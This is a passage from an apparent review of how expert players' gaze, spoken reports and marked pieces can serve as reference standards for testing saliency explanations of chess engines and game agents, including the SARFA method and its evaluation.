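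The bishop-knight experiment is the best evidence that expert gaze follows the reasons for a move. Much as in an intervention on an agent, the researchers changed one piece, which changed the right choice, and the experts' gaze shifted with it. The same design could test an agent. If the agent solves both versions, its saliency map should reverse as the experts' gaze did.

The result is a weaker reference standard for individual squares. Each region covered a good part of one side of the board, and neither included the centre, where experts often rest their eyes to see the surrounding squares. An expert's first visit to the irrelevant region also had well over half as many fixations as the first visit to the relevant one, so a single early fixation is weak evidence of what matters.

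One international master, who did not take part, decided which squares were relevant. A short mate leaves little room for disagreement, but some of the problems involved winning material or defending, and a second master might have marked different squares in those. With only one judge, there is no way to calculate how much masters would disagree. The master also judged which squares mattered to the best move, not which ones any particular player had considered. The swap is strong evidence that the players' choices depended on the bishop or knight, since players who found the best move chose differently in the two versions, but it does not provide such evidence for each of the other squares the master marked.

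The eye-movement analysis also covered only trials in which the player found the best move. This was a sensible way to compare experts and novices who had succeeded equally, although it discarded nearly half of the novices' trials. However, it makes the results less useful for checking explanations, because they show where players look before choosing a good move but not before making a mistake. If an agent plays a different move, a map from these trials describes the reasons for a move the agent did not choose.

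### Relevance set by the task

Bilalić and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by giving players a task with an obvious right answer. Players had to say whether a position contained exactly four knights and bishops, so only the knights and bishops were relevant. Eight experts with an average rating of 2108 and 15 novices did the task in a brain scanner. Technical problems left usable eye-movement data from only five of the experts and six of the novices.

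Experts took about half as long as novices. On real positions, their eyes went almost straight to the knights and bishops, while novices checked nearly every piece. The experts' first fixation after the starting one landed much closer to a relevant piece. When the pieces stood on random squares, experts could no longer aim their gaze this way, presumably because they couldn't predict where a knight or bishop would be.

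The experts were still considerably faster than novices on the random boards. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to experts' skill at identifying a piece without looking directly at it. *It Takes Two* reports a similar pattern in a piece-identification task, where novices tended to look at the piece itself and experts looked beside it or at the centre of the board.

It is clear which pieces were relevant in this experiment, but no one performs the task in a real game. Choosing a move requires a player to work out which pieces matter, rather than just find certain pieces, as in counting knights. The results support the claim that experts look efficiently at what a task demands, but they can't show that a long look at a rook during a real game means that the rook influenced the move.

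### The look of the pieces

Some features of experts' eye movements depend on how the board is drawn. Reingold and Sheridan showed 18 experts and 24 novices six small boards at a time, each with a king and two possible attackers. Players had to find the one board with a double check, in which both pieces attack the king at once. Only the board that a player was looking at showed its pieces, so players could not see the pieces on another board before looking at it.

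Half of the trials showed the pieces as ordinary chess symbols and half as letters, such as B for bishop. With symbols, experts took 3.6 seconds on average and novices 4.9. With letters, experts took 4.8 seconds and novices 5.5, so the experts' lead shrank from 1.3 seconds to 0.8. Almost everyone answered correctly either way. Reingold and Sheridan conclude that experts' memories of chess patterns preserve the appearance of the pieces as well as their meaning.

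Letters also affected where experts looked in the earlier experiment with tiny boards. Reingold and colleagues found that experts placed a larger share of their fixations directly on the pieces when letters replaced the symbols, although this change did not affect whether or why the king was in check.

So the same position can produce two different expert gaze maps, depending on the typeface. Stockfish and Leela receive the position as data, not as an image, so both versions are the same input and the programs' real reasons for a move cannot differ between them. At least part of a gaze map therefore records the work of reading the board, which these programs do not do.

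### From fixations to a usable map

The methods review *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* uses chess to illustrate the assumptions researchers must make to interpret gaze data. For an expert map, one such assumption is how large an area a fixation represents.

Researchers usually blur each fixation, spreading its weight over the surrounding squares. A narrow blur misses pieces that experts saw in their peripheral vision, while a wide blur includes them but also gives weight to unimportant pieces nearby. In the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, the window that left experts close to their normal performance covered about ten squares, which gives a rough idea of the scale. At that resolution, researchers could use a gaze map to distinguish a saliency method that marks the correct wing of the board from one that marks the wrong wing, but they could hardly distinguish a method that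 marks the bishop from one that marks the pawn next to it.

Another difficulty is that experts make few fixations. De Winter and colleagues also had their players solve timed puzzles, and in the first six, experts averaged about 12 fixations per puzzle, compared with 74 for novices. One expert solved a later puzzle in 2.65 seconds with four fixations. Even if 12 fixations all fell on different squares, 52 of the 64 squares would get none. A single expert's gaze is therefore too sparse to serve as a map, so researchers have to combine data from many players.

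Averaging gaze across players works well when a position has one winning idea and every player finds it. In a position with several good moves, the average would mix the gaze of players who chose for different reasons, and it might not closely match any player's reasons. Averaging only the players who chose the same move as the agent would be better, but that requires many players.

Even a precise gaze map would not show why a player looked somewhere. A long look at a black rook could mean that the player feared it, planned to capture it, or considered it and decided that it did not matter. Asking the player would help only partly, because players' accounts can conflict with where their eyes went. Gaze also does not show whether a piece counted for or against the move, a distinction that many saliency methods can make.

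These problems affect detailed comparisons more than coarse ones. Expert gaze is a reasonable standard for judging which part of the board matters in a tactical problem with a clear solution, at least when the players solved it. I would not use it to rank two saliency methods that already agree on the region.

### Predicting where players will look

Recording players' eye movements is slow, and a thorough test of an explanation method might need thousands of positions. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts where players look. Such a model could supply gaze maps for any number of positions that no one has viewed in a laboratory.

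The model takes a picture of a chessboard and predicts how likely players are to look at each pixel. It uses a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and a second part that learns to turn what that network detects into a gaze map. The training data came from 30 players solving 11 mating problems. Single players' maps were too sparse to learn from, so Le Louedec and colleagues averaged them into one map per problem. They then expanded the 11 examples to 6,600 by cutting the boards into smaller sections, swapping the colours of the pieces and turning the board around.

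They tested five versions, each on problems left out of its training. The average correlation between predicted and recorded maps ranged from 0.54 to 0.66. The best version had first been trained on where people look in ordinary images, which suggests that part of what it learned about gaze is not specific to chess.

The predictions got the broad distribution of attention about right, as the correlation of 0.66 shows, but they only slightly favoured the exact points where players looked. Another measure takes the predicted map's values at those points and expresses them in standard deviations above the map's average, so that chance gives 0. The five versions scored between 0.20 and 0.24 on it. The paper compares the versions only with one another, so it is unclear how much better they are than a simple rule such as marking every occupied square.

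The maps are also not specific to experts. Only nine of the 30 players counted as experts, and those nine had an average rating of 1937. Most of the others were intermediate or casual players. Stronger players look at different things, so an average across the whole group doesn't represent any particular kind of player. Le Louedec and colleagues suggest training separate models for different skill levels once there are enough recordings.

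The correlation bound shows how much prediction errors could matter. If a predicted map correlates at 0.66 with real gaze and a saliency map correlates at 0.8 with the predicted map, with all the maps covering the same positions, the saliency map's correlation with real gaze could be anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.98. This range does not include the further uncertainty about whether the players' gaze resembles the agent's reasons.

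To make up for the shortage of recordings, Le Louedec and colleagues also generated more than 120,000 artificial gaze maps from about 2,000 games on the website Lichess. For each move, the program marked the squares the piece left and landed on, with a fainter path between them, and highlighted the enemy king if the move gave check. The maps were a practical way to give the network some early training, and the researchers acknowledge the guesswork involved.

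Such maps would be nearly useless as a reference standard because they contain little beyond the move itself. A saliency method could score well by marking the piece that moved and its destination, without giving any information about why the agent moved it. In the queen sacrifice, an artificial map of this kind would mark the queen and h7 but not the bishop or the rook.

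## What strong players say about their own and others' play

Players can sometimes say why they looked at a piece, which eye movements cannot show. A spoken record might be a better reference standard than a gaze map for explanations that give reasons and not just locations. Its value depends largely on what the researcher asks the player to do.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Most research on spoken reports relies on a model that Ericsson and Simon (1998) summarise in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*. The model treats thinking as a series of thoughts that pass through short-term memory, with mental processing between them. A person can voice the thoughts but not the processing. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". These are intermediate results, spoken as they come up, and they make little sense to a listener who doesn't know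 the problem.

People who are asked to explain their thinking have to turn fragments into sentences that a listener can follow, and often have to infer reasons they did not have in mind before. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly methods, because those are easier to describe, and so changes the thinking that the researcher wanted to observe.

A master who solved the queen sacrifice on h7 while thinking aloud might say only "queen takes, king takes, rook h5, mate". If asked why it was mate, the master would add that the bishop guards g6. The master would give the same explanation whether they had checked g6 while solving the problem or had seen a pattern that looked like mate and worked out the bishop's role only when asked.

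Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the model in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03). Asking people for explanations or other extra information changed performance, usually for the better. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, which reviews this work, adds that even plain thinking aloud may affect performance on some tasks.

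This is good evidence that thinking aloud does not disturb people much. It does not show that their reports are complete or true, since a person could solve a problem normally while voicing only a tenth of the relevant thoughts. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, points out that people can report only what they attend to, so their reports leave out automatic steps. In chess, much of a player's expertise lies in those steps. Strong players pick out the relevant pieces within about a second, too quickly to describe how they did it.

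Ericsson and Simon accept that the reports are often fairly incomplete. They recommend that researchers first work out which sequences of thoughts could lead to a solution, given what the person knows, and then use the spoken fragments to identify which one the person followed.

### What de Groot's players said

The best-known chess reports come from experiments that Adriaan de Groot ran between 1938 and 1943. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) describes how he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as if the game were their own. He told them to say everything that came to mind, including ideas that failed. The players ranged from ordinary club members to six grandmasters, including Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, who had both been world champions. Some sessions took place on the ships carrying players to a 1939 tournament in Buenos Aires.

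De Groot sat across the board and wrote down what each player said, because he had no tape recorder. These records, called protocols, contain plans, calculations, judgements of the position and the moves a player considered, sometimes over half an hour. Each trial ended only when the player made a move on the board. Quite a few players announced a move and then did not play it, so saying they would play a move did not always mean they had decided on it.

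Nineteen players faced a position in which White could win by capturing a knight on d5 with a bishop. The full proof runs many moves deep, but the grandmasters needed only a short calculation to see that the capture was good. Most of the weaker players had trouble thinking of the move because it gave up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many never mentioned it in their protocols. Such protocols can show that two players looking at the same bishop were considering different moves with it, which a gaze map cannot show.

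The omission is harder to interpret for any single player. De Groot considered protocols fairly reliable for what they contain but not for what they leave out. Players are unaware of some steps in their thinking, go through others too fast to report, and find some thoughts hard to put into words. They also hold things back, for instance when they notice a mistake before saying it. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and journalist, spent a long stretch of one session making elegant remarks about the battle on the board without committing himself to any judgement. De Groot suspected that he was hiding his thinking behind them. But when many players of similar strength fail to mention the same move, the most likely explanation is that most of them overlooked it.

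Most of the players felt that speaking slowed them down. In a real game a player might mutter "he takes, I take", but de Groot needed to know which piece took what, and saying so took effort. He also thought the task made players organise their thinking more consciously than usual. Euwe hardly minded, but Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it very difficult and kept falling silent. These complaints are about speed and effort, so they do not contradict the later meta-analysis, which found a near-zero effect on how well people perform.

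To score a machine's explanation against a player's verbal protocol, a researcher needs the player to name squares and pieces that can be compared with a saliency map or a list of candidate moves. But a player who names them carefully is already partly explaining.

De Groot also wanted to know what players noticed before they began to calculate. In eight trials, he let the player study the board silently for 10 or 15 seconds, then stopped them and asked what they had seen. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* notes that people may add, drop or change steps when they recall them later, which is the usual reason for preferring reports made during a task. De Groot's short delay limits this main weakness of later reports. He judged that players could not reliably reconstruct the course of their thinking if it had lasted more than a few minutes.

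### A familiar mate that hides a shorter one

The clearest test of whether players' reports are true comes from experiments on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. When a method people had practised failed on a later puzzle, they often said the puzzle could not be solved, although people who had not practised the method solved it quickly.

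Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a chess version in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). They gave strong players a position with two ways to force mate. One was a five-move smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players had to find the shortest solution while thinking aloud.

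All of them soon found the smothered mate and then said that they were looking for something shorter. The researchers showed those who missed the shorter mate, a mate in three, a second version with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. They all then found the mate in three. Weaker players saw only the second version. The table shows the percentage of each group who found the shorter mate and how many standard deviations the group was above the average player. One standard deviation is 200 rating points.

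| Players | Standard deviations above average | Both mates possible | Familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, International Masters performed about as well as Class A players did when it was not, and Masters performed about as well as Class B players. That is a drop of three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.03 points per game. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is less precise, because both groups scored zero and an even weaker group would have done the same.

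The stronger players did well on the second version, but not because their first attempt had given them a head start. A separate group of similar strength, who saw only the second version, found the mate in 37 seconds on average, while players who had already tried the first version took 78. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar idea kept distracting players even after it had stopped working.

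The researchers then tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters, giving each group one version. As before, nobody with both mates available found the shorter one, and everybody in the other group did. The players who had found the smothered mate said they were searching for a quicker one. During that search, they looked mostly at the squares and pieces of the smothered mate and little at those of the shorter mate.

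The players were probably sincere. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) report that players were shocked to learn that the three-move mate had been there all along, and one insisted it must have been a different problem. The players correctly reported which mate they had found and what they were trying to do next. But they were wrong about how they were doing it: they believed they were considering alternatives when their attention had hardly moved.

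The change to the position is much stronger evidence than gaze, which alone would not prove this because experts can take in pieces without looking straight at them. Moving one piece changed the players' answer, so by the causal definition the availability of the smothered mate was a real reason they settled on five moves. They could not report that reason because they were unaware of it, and a machine's explanation that matched their account perfectly would also have left it out.

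### When players escape the familiar move

A familiar idea does not always mislead players. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, by Sheridan and Reingold (2013), tested 17 experts and 17 novices on four positions that each seemed to contain a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board. The checkmate did not work in any of them, and the best move was elsewhere. In one position the tempting move, bishop to a7, was still good, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, the tempting move was a blunder, and no experts and only a minority of the novices played it.

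Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to look elsewhere once they see that a familiar idea loses material, but get no such warning when the familiar move improves their position. The explanation is plausible, but only one of the four positions had a tempting move that was good, so something else about that position may have contributed. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) found a similar effect outside chess. People did worse on anagrams when some of the letters already spelled a familiar word.

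At the end of the session, the players looked at the positions again and described what they had thought about the tempting corner. Two of the eight experts who had played bishop to a7, and four of the eight novices, had not ruled out that the move led to mate. Eye tracking could not have revealed that mistake. The other nine experts said they had ruled out the mate and then looked elsewhere. Their eye movements supported this, as they spent less and less time on the corner, while the players who chose bishop to a7 kept looking at it.

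The reports also helped to explain why the nine successful experts kept looking back briefly at the corner. Some of them described planning how the best move would help their pieces there later. One, for example, wanted to bring a knight round to a6. Looking time alone might have suggested that these players couldn't let go of the familiar move. The interviews have a weakness too, because they came after 12 problems and a dotted line marked the corner for the players. That could have led them to emphasize the corner more in their accounts than they had in their thinking.

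Players' reports matched their gaze on which idea they had rejected, but in the earlier experiment the two differed on how widely the players were searching. People seem to report more accurately on particular moves than on how open-minded they were.

### Commentators explaining other players

Experts also explain games they are not playing. Their commentary is attractive material for testing explanations because it is plentiful and already in words. But commentators must infer the players' thoughts from what happens in the game.

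In *How the Experts Do It* (2018), Dodge, Penney and colleagues studied professional commentary on StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time on a map that each can only partly see. They took one game from each of ten professional matches, with 16 commentators working in pairs, and sorted 1,024 explanations by the question each answered. They counted an explanation more than once if it answered several questions.

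| What the explanation gave | Number |
|---|---|
| What was happening | 595 |
| What could happen | 376 |
| How to play in general | 233 |
| How good an action was | 112 |
| Why a player did something | 27 |
| Why a player did not do something | 6 |

In fewer than 3% of the explanations, commentators said why a player had done something. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the audience may have known the game well enough not to need reasons, or that the commentators may not have had time to give them. To explain an action, a commentator has to connect it with something that happened earlier or might happen later, and new events kept interrupting. Commentators often hinted at a reason instead, for example by describing an attack and then saying what the other player would need to stop it.

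A researcher who used this commentary as a reference standard would therefore have very few stated reasons to compare against. Commentary written with more time, such as a master's notes on a finished chess game, would probably contain more, but the annotator would still be inferring what the players had thought.

What people believe about a player may also influence how they explain its play. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had ten pairs of students with StarCraft experience watch a match between two human professionals, but told them that one player was an AI. The students believed it. One guessed that the player "must have been programmed" to repeat a certain action, and said that it did another task well because it was an AI. No group watched the same match knowing that both players were human, so the experiment does not show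 how much the label changed the students' explanations overall.

### Experts judging AlphaStar

Penney and colleagues then studied how experts explained a real agent. AlphaStar, from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten two professional players, known as TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. The researchers analysed the live commentary by Artosis and others, Artosis's later review of the recorded games, and MaNa's review of his own games.

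Some of AlphaStar's habits baffled the commentators. Professionals normally use buildings to wall off the entrance to their base, which the commentators regarded as the best way to play, but AlphaStar rarely did. When it finally built a wall against MaNa, he complained that he could see no tendencies in its play. This may be because DeepMind used five different networks under the name AlphaStar, while MaNa was looking for the habits of a single player.

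The experts also changed their minds about what counted as a mistake. Players had long agreed that 16 workers were enough to mine the minerals at one base, but AlphaStar often had more than 20. The commentators first treated the extra workers as close to useless. After a string of AlphaStar wins, Artosis wondered whether human professionals had been making too few workers, and MaNa had 21 in a later exhibition match. If researchers had judged explanations against the commentators' first opinions, they would have marked down any that presented the extra workers as useful.

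Artosis later compared the two sides' incomes and found that the extra workers did bring in more. He suggested two further benefits: losing a few workers in a raid would hurt AlphaStar less, and it could send the spare ones to its next base. These are good reasons to build extra workers, but nothing in the recordings shows that either was AlphaStar's reason. Artosis warned against rationalising everything the agent did, and Penney and colleagues make the same point about explanations people construct after the event.

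Raids might explain how AlphaStar acquired the habit of building extra workers without explaining why it built them in a particular game. Perhaps the extra workers helped it survive raids during training, so training strengthened the habit. If the finished network then built them whether or not a raid was likely, the threat of a raid would not be the reason for the choice, because removing the threat would not change it.

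Experts could also disagree about a single action. In one game, AlphaStar built a pylon, a cheap support building, inside MaNa's base. Artosis at first called it about as worthless as anything could be, but after studying it for about eight minutes, he decided that it had gained time for an attack. MaNa, who was already losing 4–0, had assumed during the game that AlphaStar had a master plan, but after reviewing the recording, he decided that its play had made no sense and that he should have won. Both men knew the game extremely well and had the replay to study. Only two people reviewed the recordings this way, so it is hard to say how often experts would disagree, but their accounts could not both be treated as the correct explanation.

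### Choosing reports for a reference standard

Think-aloud reports are the best spoken evidence of which moves a strong player considered, what replies the player expected and why the player rejected a line. They are therefore well suited to testing explanations that list an agent's candidate moves or the continuations it examined. They are less suited to testing saliency maps, since a player may rely on a piece without naming it.

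Because players' omissions are such weak evidence, an explanation could gain credit for including a move or piece that players mentioned, but should not lose credit merely for including one that they left out. Researchers would then have to limit how many items a method could mark, so that it could not score well by marking everything.

Players' reports made soon after a short problem can help researchers interpret where the players looked, as they did for the experts who kept looking back at the tempting corner. Such reports are poor evidence for general claims such as "I compared all the alternatives", which the players in the smothered-mate experiment would have sincerely made.

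Explanations given on request and commentary show what a knowledgeable person finds clear and convincing, so they can serve as a standard for plausibility. They also contain facts about the position that anyone can check, such as that the bishop guards g6. But an expert's explanation of an agent's choice is a hypothesis about the agent's real reasons, however confident the expert sounds.

Researchers can test such a hypothesis by changing the position, as Bilalić and colleagues did to expose the hidden influence of the smothered mate. If a master says that the queen sacrifice works because of the bishop, researchers can remove the bishop and show the position to the master and the agent again.

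## Chess saliency maps scored against pieces marked by experts

A researcher can ask strong players to mark the pieces that matter instead of tracking their eyes or interviewing them. The marks are easy to compare with a saliency map because both identify particular pieces. Puri and colleagues collected such marks to test SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the method that produced the maps of the queen sacrifice and the bishop move to b6. No other study uses experts' judgments so directly as an answer key for a chess program.

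Human judgement came into the project early. On the website for *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted to understand the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned through reinforcement learning, and that existing methods missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones. To say that, they must already have had a view, based on chess knowledge, of which pieces were important.

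### How SARFA scores a piece

SARFA removes one piece, runs the engine again and compares the values of the moves before and after. It uses only moves that are legal in both positions. Write *s* for the original position, *s*′ for the position without the piece, and *â* for the move to explain. The chosen move's share of the total is

P(*s*, *â*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *â*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where the sum runs over all the moves *a*.

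The drop in this share, Δp = P(*s*, *â*) − P(*s*′, *â*), measures what Puri and colleagues call specificity. If removing a piece makes every move worse by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The other ingredient, relevance, is meant to discount pieces that matter mainly to other moves. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, works out the shares of the remaining moves among themselves (P_rem), and measures how much these change:

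D = Σ P_rem(*s*′, *a*) · ln(P_rem(*s*′, *a*) / P_rem(*s*, *a*)), and K = 1 / (1 + D).

D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the other moves keep their relative shares, and it grows as those shares shift. K therefore starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean of two numbers is at most twice the smaller one, so a piece scores well only if both of its values are reasonably high.

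As a made-up example, suppose Stockfish compares three moves and values bishop to b6 at 2, bishop to b4 at 1 and a king move at 0. Bishop to b6 then has a share of 0.67. The table gives the SARFA scores of three pieces, along with their scores from two older methods that Puri and colleagues use for comparison. Iyer and colleagues (2018) score a piece by how much the chosen move's value falls. One of the maps by Greydanus and colleagues (2018) uses half the square of the change in the position's value, taken here as the value of its best move.

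| Piece removed | New values | Δp | K | SARFA | Iyer | Greydanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.5 |
| White queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 |

SARFA scores the knight and the queen as its designers intended. The Greydanus map does not distinguish between the three pieces, and the Iyer map assigns the queen saliency it should not have.

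The pawn is a problem for SARFA. The relevance term, K, is meant to discount a piece that only holds back another move, but it barely lowers the pawn's score, which would have been 0.58 with K at 1. A bigger side effect doesn't bring a bigger discount either. If bishop to b4 became overwhelmingly good, K would fall no lower than 0.76, because that move already held most of the share among the alternatives, and the pawn's score would rise to 0.71, above the knight's. If bishop to b4 improves only to 1.5, the pawn scores 0.17, mainly because the share of bishop to b6 barely drops. K can lower the score more when the improved move had looked poor, falling to about 0.23 for a move that started with a thirtieth of the alternatives' share.

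The pawn's high score may be justified, though, because the pawn is one of the causes of Stockfish's choice. Without it, Stockfish would play bishop to b4 instead. Experts would probably mark the knight and not the pawn, so a comparison with their marks would count the score of 0.55 against SARFA, even though 0.55 reflects the pawn's effect on the engine's choice better than a score of 0 would.

The scores also depend on the unit used for the engine's values. Dividing all the values in the example by ten cuts the knight's score from 0.62 to 0.09. The knight still ranks above the pawn, but any fixed cutoff for calling a piece important would have to change.

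The formula does not cover the piece that makes the move, because removing it makes the move illegal. The map of the queen sacrifice highlights the queen, so the program must treat the moving piece as a special case. A scale from 0 to 1 also cannot represent pieces that count against a move, such as a defender that nearly refutes it.

### A hundred puzzles and three experts

The dataset contains 100 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and Puri and colleagues kept the pieces that at least two players had marked.

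A majority vote removes some individual mistakes. If each of the three experts independently had a 20% chance of wrongly marking a pawn, it would end up on the final list about 10% of the time. The vote doesn't correct for habits the experts share, such as leaving out a piece whose role is too obvious to mention. It also hides disagreement, because a piece marked by two experts counts the same as one marked by all three.

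Puri and colleagues score maps with ROC curves. A piece counts as important if its score is above a cutoff, and lowering the cutoff tends to catch more of the marked pieces but also more unmarked ones. The curve plots the proportion of marked pieces caught against the proportion of unmarked pieces wrongly included, for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked piece has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose experts mark the queen, rook and bishop in the queen sacrifice, and the map also scores ten other pieces. If its only error is to put one pawn above the bishop, it orders 29 of the 30 pairs of marked and unmarked pieces correctly, for an AUC of 0.97.

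SARFA's AUC on the dataset was 0.92, higher than either older method's. How good this is depends on whether empty squares count. On a board with 20 pieces, four of them marked, a map that scored pieces at random would have an AUC of 0.5 over the pieces, but about 0.87 if the 44 empty squares also counted as correctly unmarked. Puri and colleagues refer to the score of "the piece on the square", which suggests that they left the empty squares out.

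The researchers also tried Δp alone, K alone and several other ways of combining the two, and the harmonic mean did best. They describe its maps as more accurate, meaning closer to the experts' marks. If this comparison influenced their choice of formula, the same 100 puzzles were used both to design the method and to test it, and the 0.92 is somewhat inflated.

To check robustness, the researchers removed from each puzzle a random piece that the experts had not marked, then recomputed the maps. They repeated this with a piece that SARFA had scored low. The AUC was 0.92 both times. Removing an unimportant piece therefore did not reduce the maps' average agreement with the experts, although individual maps could still have changed.

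### What the agreement measures

SARFA removes a piece from the position and records how the engine's values change, which is nearly how one would build the causal map C. For single removals, the part of the score that comes from Δp is therefore faithful almost by definition. The 0.92 shows that SARFA's maps match the experts, but that match does not make this part of the score any more faithful.

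The comparison makes more sense as a test of the experts' marks than of SARFA's map. If the map is close to C, its agreement with the marks is evidence of how well expert judgements predict what Stockfish depends on, which is the quantity b in the correlation bound. The AUC of 0.92 cannot be used in that formula because it is not a correlation, but it does suggest that b is fairly high for Stockfish in puzzles of this type.

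However, Δp is an imperfect stand-in for C. Stockfish plays its highest-valued move, and the shares exist only inside SARFA's formula, so removing a piece can lower the chosen move's share without changing the choice. A more direct test would compare the proportion of marked pieces whose removal makes Stockfish play a different move with the same proportion for unmarked pieces. Puri and colleagues already had to run the engine on those altered positions to compute their maps. Publishing the two proportions would have shown, without relying on a saliency formula, how well the experts' marks identified the pieces that affect Stockfish's choice.

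The older methods scored lower because they measure something other than what the experts marked. Iyer and colleagues' map correctly shows how far a move's value falls, and the Greydanus map correctly shows a change in the position's value, but the experts marked the pieces that a particular move needs. Expert marks can therefore help detect that a method measures the wrong thing, even when it measures that thing accurately.

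The puzzles also raise the agreement because each has a single winning move, which leaves a player and an engine less room to depend on different pieces. The experts' marks apply only to that move, so a useful test would be to run SARFA on a weak program that fails many of the puzzles. Faithful maps of its mistakes should match the marks less closely. If they matched just as well, something would be wrong with the maps.

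A saliency map and an expert can mark exactly the same pieces for different reasons. In another of Puri and colleagues' positions, Black sacrifices a rook on d4 because the white queen must guard both a pawn on g2 against mate and a rook on a5, and a bishop move to b4 will attack the queen and that rook together. An expert would mark the queen because it is overloaded. An agent might depend on the queen only because the bishop can attack it, but its saliency map would mark the same square.

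The experts made deliberate judgements about a known move, so their marks are closer to explanations given on request than to eye movements. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the page that announced the data, presents the marks as a record of "what experts actually pay attention to", but nobody measured attention. The marks are more precise than gaze data, since a mark can separate the bishop from the pawn beside it.

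Gaze data from puzzles could help check the experts' marks. In *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan recorded the eye movements of 30 people on 15 puzzles and turned them into saliency maps. Successful players tended to focus on critical areas of the board. This fits with a link between where players look and which pieces experts mark, but areas are a coarser unit than pieces.

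### Maps as hints for players

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped people to solve puzzles. In one version of the paper, 15 players rated 1600 to 2000 worked on ten puzzles, and saw each puzzle either with no map or with a map from one of the three methods. The website describes a larger study, with 40 "expert" players and 15 puzzles. Players in that rating range would have counted as intermediates in most of the eye-movement experiments. The version with 15 players gives these results:

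| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus | Iyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 37.48% | 59.51% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 52.95 | 60.23 | 59.75 |

SARFA's maps helped most, and Iyer and colleagues' maps were only slightly better than no map. According to the paper's introduction, SARFA reduced solving time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but that figure matches the comparison with no map. The reduction compared with the two older maps is 11 to 12%.

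If the attempts were spread evenly, each percentage for the 15 players is based on fewer than 40 attempts, so chance could easily produce the 13-point gap between SARFA and Iyer. Chance is much less likely to explain the 35-point gap between SARFA and Greydanus.

Players shown the Greydanus maps answered 17 seconds sooner than players without a map but were right far less often. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The shorter times suggest that players followed the highlights instead of ignoring them.

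These maps came from an engine that had presumably solved the puzzle, so a map that highlighted the few pieces in the winning line revealed part of the answer. The experiment gives teachers some evidence about which maps are useful, but a better solving rate is no evidence that one map reflects the engine's reasoning more accurately than another.

### Kings, pins and empty squares

SARFA scores pieces by removing them, but it skips any removal that would produce an illegal position, so kings never get a score. In the queen sacrifice, an expert might well mark the black king because the whole attack is aimed at it. Whoever scores the map then has to drop the king from the comparison or count it as a miss.

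The same rule affects pins. Suppose it is White's turn, with a white bishop on b5, a black knight on c6, the black king on e8 and nothing on d7. The knight is pinned, because moving it would expose the king. White's best move might be to attack the knight a second time, in which case the knight is the main reason for the move. But removing the knight would leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules do not allow, so SARFA has no score for the knight.

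Removing pieces cannot score empty squares either, so Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces there, such as a black pawn on h6 in the queen sacrifice. But the result depends on which piece the researcher adds. A black knight on h6 would block the rook's check too, but it would also add a new defender.

Later researchers have worked on these gaps. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021), by Fritz and Fürnkranz, proposes adjustments for chess. A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts a general technique called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the program on each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the alterations. The size of each term shows how much the corresponding part of the input mattered.

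The adapted version moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can score the king. If the black king were on the other side of the board, the queen sacrifice would be pointless, and the king's score would reflect the resulting change in the engine's choice. Moving a piece also helps to distinguish the piece from its role, such as the bishop's role in guarding g6. But a moved piece can take on a new role on its new square, so the measured effect combines the loss of the old role with the gain of the new one.

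On 102 puzzles, the adapted LIME performed about as well as the best existing methods. It covered the kings, which methods based on removing pieces leave out, but had no reported gain in overall performance. This may mean that leaving out those pieces hardly affects scores on this kind of test.

### Redundant pieces and later positions

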